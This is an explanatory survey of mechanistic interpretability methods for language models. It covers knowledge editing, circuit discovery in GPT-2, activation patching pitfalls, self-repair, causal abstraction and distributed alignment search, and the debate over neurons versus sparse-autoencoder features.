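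In tests on 7,500 false facts, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits around the middle layers generalised best, as expected from the tracing.

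Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this agreement held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME could edit each fact there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13.

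ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little of the variation, at most an extra 3.2%, with three other editing procedures and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream, which would mean that many layers could store a fact even though only some of them do.

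The result refutes the seemingly safe inference that if editing certain weights changes an answer, the answer originally came from those weights. Successful editing shows only that changing the weights can control the answer. Tracing finds where information passes through the activations during one run. *Weight Patching* (2026) patches both weights and activations between a specialised model and its base model, to look separately for the source of a behaviour and the places where it takes effect.

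### A circuit for choosing a name

Most of these experiments rank components without showing how they work together. Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 gave the name that appeared only once, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

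They used path patching, which replaces a head's output along chosen connections and leaves its other connections alone. The replacement values came from similar sentences with three unrelated names. They began at the output and found a few late heads that affected it directly, then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on backwards. The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads in seven groups, and the main steps are:

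- **Duplicate token heads**, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for the subject, "John") move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next group attend less to "John".
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. They called this faithfulness and pointed out that it isn't enough, because a complete circuit should also respond to damage as the full network does. In the example network, a circuit made of a and d, with c fixed at its average of 0, copies the input perfectly. But setting a to 0 when x is 1 makes the circuit give 0, while the full network still gives 1.

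Removing heads at random or in whole groups suggested that the circuit was nearly complete. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Some of the difficulty comes from backup heads, which start copying names when the name movers are gone. The study also left open what the feedforward blocks do.

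The circuit led to a successful prediction about new sentences. If the model avoids names that appear twice, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about John's gift, GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. Still, an explanation should let us answer what-if questions like this one, and a list of important heads would not have done so.

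Anyone who draws a circuit diagram also assumes that a head's measured effect stays the same when other heads change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one component at a time cannot generally test this. Suppose component A feeds component B, and B's output is a straight-line function of A's. Patching A moves B along that line, and patching B leaves A unchanged. No run has both A changed and B off the line, so these experiments miss any interaction that appears only in that case. If the output may be any cubic polynomial in the two components, they can determine only 7 of its 10 degrees of freedom. With five components, they can determine 16 of 56.

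The remedy is to change both parts at once. Kadu and colleagues did this with an S-inhibition head and a name mover, and found that in the median run, changing the first altered the second's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size. They repeated the test successfully on 24 new prompts. The assumption behind the published circuit therefore seems sound, at least for that connection.

### Activations that never occur

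A patch can also change more than the researcher intends. Suppose the aim is to change only which city a model represents. The vector for "Eiffel Tower" may also contain information about France or about towers, which could make "Paris" more likely by another route. The patch is then fat-handed with respect to the city. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists among the method's main risks patching correlated variables together and creating hidden states that the network would not normally produce.

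Making the patch narrower reduces the first risk but can increase the second. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short proof. Suppose two units' normal activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. Combining the first value of (r, 0) with the second value of (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. The same problem arises for almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the units. Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from their normal distribution.

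This is related to the fat-handed problem because the unnatural combination is itself a change, and the network may respond to it instead of to the variable under study. In the example network, x and a are always equal in normal runs. Computing the direct effect requires x = 1 with a = 0. The whole effect then passes through c, which becomes 1 under this combination but never does in normal runs. The result correctly describes what happens when a is missing, but it would be misleading as an account of how the network usually copies its input.

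Grant and colleagues therefore hold that whether such a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. It is harmless to claims about behaviour if it has no effect on later layers, but "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. Those pathways may even produce the expected answer, which would seem to confirm a false explanation.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways on purpose. They added units to four language models, each with a threshold just above any value that the test sentences produced, so the models' answers did not change. They then ran 1.4 million interventions and switched the added pathways off to see which successes depended on them. The distance between a patched activation and its nearest normal neighbours, an obvious warning sign, did worse than guessing when the task was to choose "he" or "she".

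A better test holds the later units within their normal ranges and checks whether the network still gives the same answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored between 0.82 and 1 at identifying false successes when individual units left their normal range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

The danger was greatest for methods that search for the change that best produces the desired answer. When easily detectable pathways were in place, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly through them. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one search in Qwen2.5-7B, on choosing singular or plural verbs, but Liu and Chen had barred that search from the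 directions likely to contain the genuine signal. Ordinary patching therefore looks safer than the theory alone suggests, although the check could have missed abnormal combinations.

### How much a circuit's score means

Even when an intervention is sound, its score depends on the details of the test. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) ran the name task on altered sentences, restored selected heads to their normal activations, and measured how much of the normal logit difference returned. Restoring three name movers recovered 96.4%, while the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues had kept 87% in their own test. The higher score does not necessarily make the smaller circuit a better explanation, because the name movers' normal activations already contain the results of all the earlier steps. Wang and colleagues required their circuit to carry out those steps with the other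 heads ablated.

The results also depend on how severe the intervention is. Asiaee compared a small digit-recognising network with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of receiving its activation from another image, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Joshi and colleagues rightly caution that ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises.

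Chance adds further uncertainty, and researchers often report a single average without a margin of error. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound puts the true average within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after n randomly chosen tests. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.03. This holds only if the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. A simple correction for checking the results along the way and stopping at any time widens the margin to 0.07. Picking the best of 144 heads after testing them all also requires a correction, for example dividing δ by 144, which widens 0.03 to about 0.047.

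Asiaee uses the low variance of the scores to cut the margin for the name circuits from 0.07 to about 0.005 while still allowing early stopping. Such guarantees apply to the score under the chosen intervention, but they do not show that the score measures the right thing.

For that, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. Many have used the name circuit as a reference when testing programs that search for circuits automatically, but the reference is imperfect. A program that correctly finds a component Wang and colleagues missed would be marked wrong. The circuit is also famous enough for language models to have learned about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and refers to the "canonical heads reported for GPT-2-small", but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.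 An AI agent that names the right heads may therefore be recalling the literature instead of analysing the network.

Other benchmarks use networks built to contain a known circuit or, like Liu and Chen's, trained models with a known addition. These benchmarks have a definite right answer, but a designed mechanism may be easier to find than one produced by training.

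## Networks that compensate for removed parts

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers do most of the copying of "Mary" to the end of the sentence about John's gift. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads made up most of the loss, raising their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs reduced the margin by another 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

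This is close to preemption, but it isn't a pure case, because the backups already contribute something in normal runs.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup heads, suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

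"The Hydra Effect" measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts. A layer's direct effect is the amount that its own output, once added to the residual stream, contributes to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is the amount by which that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer's output also deprives later layers of information, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. In one example, removing the output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. The paper named this compensation after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

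Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. A head's average self-repair therefore doesn't reliably show what happened in any one answer.

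### Where the compensation comes from

Some compensation involves no other component. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of that, and its removal scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

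Another part of the compensation comes from components that normally counteract the removed one. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though no backup has taken over.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero (λ = 0) to its opposite (λ = −1), and measured how much each later unit supported the verdict. The contribution followed a straight line,

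E(λ) = own + γλ

for 68 of the 81 units, where "own" and γ are constants for each unit. (For simplicity, this leaves out a difference in "own" between true and false statements.) In 52 units γ was negative, so they supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. They reason that a backup which switches on when needed would stay flat up to some threshold and then rise, whereas a straight line indicates a response that was there all along.

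The example network shows a gap in that reasoning. With x at 1, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 to 0 raises c from 0 to 0.5 to 1. This is a straight line, even though c contributes nothing in a normal run, so a straight line rules out a threshold but not a backup that is inactive until needed. The better evidence is that some of the counterweights measurably opposed the verdict before anyone intervened. But GPT-2's backup heads supported the right name all along, so a single mechanism probably does not cover every case.

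Parts of a network often oppose each other even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they removed the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input, the later layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between neighbouring layers, even though it has backup heads.

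It is unclear why training produces this compensation, since parts are never removed when the model is in use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream holds a draft of the answer, and that many layers improve it where needed. If the first head able to make an improvement is missing, a later head makes it instead. In support, they report that GPT-2's backup heads start copying names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. However, some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to have replacements, which is evidence against this explanation.

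### Compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured compensation on the name task in six Pythia models trained on the same data. They removed heads from each model until the lost direct contribution was 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the margin ended about 0.05 above normal. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by about 0.38.

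Much of the difference comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name. They subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model had less suppression to lift. Backups still mattered in the largest model. In a separate test that removed 0.85 logits, the margin fell by 0.58 when the backups could respond and by 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues held them at their normal outputs. Changes in other heads may partly cancel the backups' help. The trend comes from a single task, which is too little evidence to assume that compensation disappears in models much larger than these.

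### What single removals miss

Mueller (2024) argued that most causal methods in interpretability research inherit the known problems of counterfactual theories, because they change one component at a time and look for a change in the output. One problem is overdetermination. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, which is already near its maximum when either is active. Removing just one hardly changes the third neuron's activity, so a researcher may conclude that neither is a cause. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise warns that a part may have a role even if removing it changes nothing. Preemption, in which a backup takes over when the active cause is removed, is easier to handle, but only if the researcher finds the active cause and removes it before testing the other components.

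Dependence in networks is also often not transitive, as in the case of the hiker who ducks. In the example network, y depends on d and d depends on a, but y does not depend on a. Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee transitivity: the first variable can produce every value of the middle one, and every path from the first to the last runs through the middle one. The second condition fails here because a also affects y through c. It will fail for most neurons in a large network because there are many parallel routes to the output. The whole residual stream at a given layer would meet this condition as the middle variable, but it is too big to interpret as one variable.

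This affects published circuits. Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, continues a numbered list with "4". Their circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing led into it, because the method kept only features that affected the final answer. Mueller repeated the search with the activation of that feature as the outcome. This revealed a chain:

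- Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers.
- Features in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order.
- Features in layer 2 detect increasing sequences.

In the example network, likewise, a search that requires every unit to affect y keeps d and discards a, so d seems to have no cause. Searching instead for units that affect d finds a. This approach also picks up less relevant features. Mueller's search, for example, found features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the test data more than counting.

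### Additive effects and overdetermination

The obvious reply is that neural networks mostly add things up. If two units each contribute 1 to a sum, removing one lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and the researcher sees it. True overdetermination requires something that flattens the sum, for example

y = min(1, d + c)

with c and d both at 1. Removing either one then leaves y at 1. Mueller accepted that effects are generally additive, and conceded that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. But researchers usually discard effects below some threshold, so a small contribution can still disappear from the final diagram.

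Later experiments have partly filled the gap, though the model they used, GPT-2 small, is not a large one. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched it for "OR gates", where any one of several connections is enough to activate the component that receives them. Removing one connection from the gates they identified had little effect on the output. The connections in a gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected if the causes are interchangeable.

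The evidence from larger networks is less clear. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of the heads did not. Single removals still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads' effects were detectable in the logits even when the answer stayed the same.

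Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every combination of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions. In one about *The Lion King*, the first step leads to "Simba" and the second to "Scar". Giving all 12 neurons their activations from the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two sets with no neurons in common could each produce this effect.

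The switch to "Simba" had alternative sufficient causes, but the original answer, "Scar", was not overdetermined. If disturbing either set is enough to lose "Scar", then "Scar" needed both. The effects were also close to additive, with a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects accounting for 84% to 90% of the variation between combinations.

### Removal and insertion in the example network

Testing a component in both directions catches much of what removal misses. For removal, the input x is 1 and the researcher sets a unit to 0. For insertion, x is 0 and the researcher sets the unit to 1. The equations d = a, c = ReLU(x − a) and y = d + c give:

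| Unit changed | Output after removal (normally 1) | Output after insertion (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

Removal finds only d, while insertion finds a, c and d and correctly leaves out b. But insertion doesn't distinguish a, which is active whenever x is 1, from c, which is never active in normal operation. It finds every unit that could produce the output, whether or not the network uses it to do so.

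Removing a and c together gives y = 0 + 0 = 0, which reveals the backup. Removing more units can also mislead. Removing d alone gives 0, but removing a and d together gives 1, because the loss of a activates c. The four units have 16 possible subsets, including the empty one. Removing a subset makes the output 0 in eight cases, when the subset contains d without a or contains both a and c.

Chen and colleagues combine the two tests to classify connections. If both removal and insertion detect a connection, its effect is additive. If only insertion detects it, it belongs to an OR gate. If only removal detects it, it belongs to an AND gate, where the output needs every input, so inserting one alone has no effect. Applied to units, this rule would put a and c in an OR gate. That is reasonable, but preemption and overdetermination produce the same test results, and telling them apart requires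 looking at the normal run, where c is 0.

### Joint tests and their cost

Gong and colleagues offer a way to find backups that takes less computation. They remove the known components, then measure how much more effect removing each remaining component has. In the example network, removing c changes nothing while a is present but lowers y by 1 once a is gone. Removing b changes nothing in either case. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at picking out GPT-2's eight known backup heads, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. In eight other models, adding the heads it chose improved circuits more than adding random heads did. However, the researcher has to supply the components to remove first, and with true overdetermination, no single removal has an effect that would identify one.

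Varied data can help distinguish components that only seem redundant. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make country names more likely. They look redundant on a narrow set of questions, but texts about only one of the subjects would tell them apart.

Testing every combination is feasible only for small groups. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which picks the component with the largest effect and then adds others one at a time. In the example network, a greedy removal search picks d, which drops the output to 0, and the search can stop without trying a and c together.

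## Matching a network to an algorithm

A list of every component that influences an output, backups included, doesn't show what each component computes or how the results combine, so a researcher can't use it to predict the effect of an untested change. A researcher could make that prediction with an algorithm, meaning a short set of steps with a known purpose. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a network carries out a given algorithm. The algorithm has to produce the same outputs as the network and predict how those outputs change when someone alters the network's activations. The second requirement is needed because different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

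### Comparing two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task that psychologists have given to young children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no if only one does. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂:

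- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0
- C = 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 (no)

They also wrote down a network for the task, with weights set by hand. Each input is 0 or 1 here. Using p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄, its equations are:

- First layer: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- Second layer: g₁ = ReLU(p − q), g₂ = ReLU(q − p), g₃ = p, g₄ = q
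- Output: y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. The sum p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q does the same for the second pair. If only one pair matches, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is no. If neither matches, y = ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, so the answer is yes. The last two weights have to be negative, because with +0.99 y would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the answer would wrongly be no.

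Setting the hidden units to zero one at a time shows that six of the eight can change an answer: all four in the first layer, plus g₁ and g₂. That list is correct, but it does not show that h₁ and h₂ together register whether the first pair matches.

### Intervening and translating

To compare the network with the algorithm, we need a translation from activations to the algorithm's variables. Let τ be the rule that B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ is 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C is 1 if y = 0. The inputs translate as themselves, and τ ignores the second layer. For an intervention i on the network, let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

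τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i))

A network matches an algorithm only if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm under that intervention.

Here is one test. The base input is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source input is (1, 0, 1, 1). We run the network on the base input but copy h₁ and h₂ from the source run:

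| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with h₁, h₂ from source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, p and q are both 1, so y = ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0 and the network outputs yes, although it output no for both original inputs. The algorithm predicts this because copying B₁ = 0 from the source leaves both pairs marked as different, so C = 1.

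The match holds only for activations that some input can produce. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1. If a researcher forces them to 1 while the second pair matches, τ gives B₁ = 1 and the algorithm predicts yes. But p is 2 and y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network answers no. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves the translation undefined for intermediate activations that no input produces. An algorithm that passes the test explains the network within its normal range but may not explain what happens outside it.

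Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the general condition in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". Beckers and Halpern added stricter requirements in 2019. In their strictest version, a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, and no two groups overlap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues then relaxed the rule against overlap. They allow interventions that edit the way an activation is computed instead of overwriting the activation, which lets several of the algorithm's variables share the same neurons.

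They also show that any constructive translation consists of three steps. In the pairs network, the first step ignores some units (the second layer), the second merges others into one variable (h₁ and h₂ into B₁), and the third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different". The third step is why "red" explains the pecking of Yablo's pigeon better than "scarlet" does.

### Scoring the match

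Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report a score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network's translated answer agrees with the algorithm's:

accuracy = patches with the same answer / patches tried

The pairs network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source for patching B₁, another 256 for patching B₂, and 16³ = 4,096 for patching both from separate sources. The network scores 100% on all of them because its answer depends only on whether p and q are equal.

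A wrong grouping scores lower. Suppose a researcher assumes that h₁ and h₃ together represent B₁, and copies those two units instead. The network's output then matches the algorithm's on 146 of the 256 combinations, or 57%, which is little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The network's output is still correct for every unpatched input, so measuring ordinary accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

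### Variables spread across neurons

Training does not usually produce networks this tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a small network to show how a correct algorithm can fail the test. The task is to say whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

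h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0. For the input (1, 1), this gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08. The result is negative for the other three inputs, so the network is right on all four.

Does h₁ represent x₁? Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. An algorithm that stores the two inputs separately predicts that copying the first one will change the answer to yes. Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers no. But the weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, and the network has only rotated its inputs. If we rotate the activations back,

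z₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

z₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

then copying z₁ and undoing the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The network now answers yes, as predicted. Both variables were present all along, but each was spread over both neurons.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, finds one by gradient descent:

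1. Choose a layer, a variable of the algorithm, and a number k of dimensions to assign to it. Start with any rotation matrix R.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by R.
3. Replace the first k entries of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R to turn the result back into ordinary activations, and let the later layers run.
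5. Compare the output with the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap.
6. Adjust R slightly to bring the two closer, and repeat with new inputs. The network's weights never change.

The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Choosing k takes trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaces this step with a learned mask that determines how much of each rotated dimension comes from the source. Grant and colleagues describe a more general alignment map, which can be any invertible function that gradient descent can learn. In their version, some dimensions hold activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

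### Same or different in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the pairs task, using random vectors as the objects. It was always right, even about vectors it had never seen. They then looked for B₁ and B₂ in each layer. The best scores, with 0.50 as the level of guessing, were:

| Search | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
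| Search through groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Groups of neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

With a rotation, the first layer matched the algorithm perfectly. Without one, a researcher would have concluded that the network solved the task some other way. (The search through groups tried only windows of neighbouring neurons, which is presumably why the groups in the last row could beat it.)

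They also tested a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. This algorithm also solves the task, but it scored no more than 0.55 in any layer. Splitting the dimensions for B₁ with a second rotation did not recover the identity of the first object either. The network seems to have computed the relation itself and discarded the objects' identities.

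The same check had a different result in BERT, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, but with "not" in both sentences the implication runs the other way. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. A rotation of layer 9 scored 1.00, while none of the groups of neurons tested scored above 0.60 in any layer. But the dimensions matched to the second variable could be split into one part for each word, with a score of 0.98. BERT had stored "taxi" and "car" there, not the relation between them. So a perfect score does not guarantee that the dimensions matched to a variable represent what the variable is supposed to stand for.

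A further check used networks with random weights, which could only guess at the pairs task. No rotation raised the score in small networks, but some did in networks with hidden layers far larger than the 16-number input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that the method can't create new behaviour out of random structure. But it also shows that, with a large enough layer, the search can raise the score even when the network has learned nothing.

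More flexible maps increase this danger. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a device that computes whether x₁ = x₂, stores the result as D₁ and never uses it. The device computes its answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. If we rename D₁ as B₁, and define B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂, the device's states translate exactly into those of the natural algorithm. But setting D₁ alone doesn't affect the answer. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, we have to set D₁ to 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. It is doubtful that a device carries out an algorithm if we have to rebuild it to run the test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there are no limits on the map.

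Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps such as rotations, though this may exclude some genuine variables. For example, in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, the direction of a vector stores the symbol and its length stores the symbol's position, and no rotation can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

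### Neurons, directions or features

Distributed alignment search requires an algorithm to look for. Nobody has one for much of what a language model does, so researchers need another way to choose the variables. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

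The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them. Confusion is rare if the concepts seldom occur together.

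A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so that most are zero for any given input. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder with three features could rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) from the second feature alone. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it.

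This method requires no algorithm in advance, but the training doesn't test whether a feature affects the network's output. A feature is therefore only a candidate causal variable until someone intervenes on it. Good overall scores don't show that a feature is causal either, because they often fail to distinguish features that reflect learned computation from artefacts.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the detour was unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier helped develop methods for studying single neurons, now thinks the field misread its classic evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. Researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in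 Inception v1's last layer, and he blames the architecture for this. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in feedforward blocks are as sparse a set of variables as the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" both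 times, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, so it looks clearly polysemantic only if its output is ignored. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though better than keyword searches.

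Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-invented distributed alignment search, called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood.

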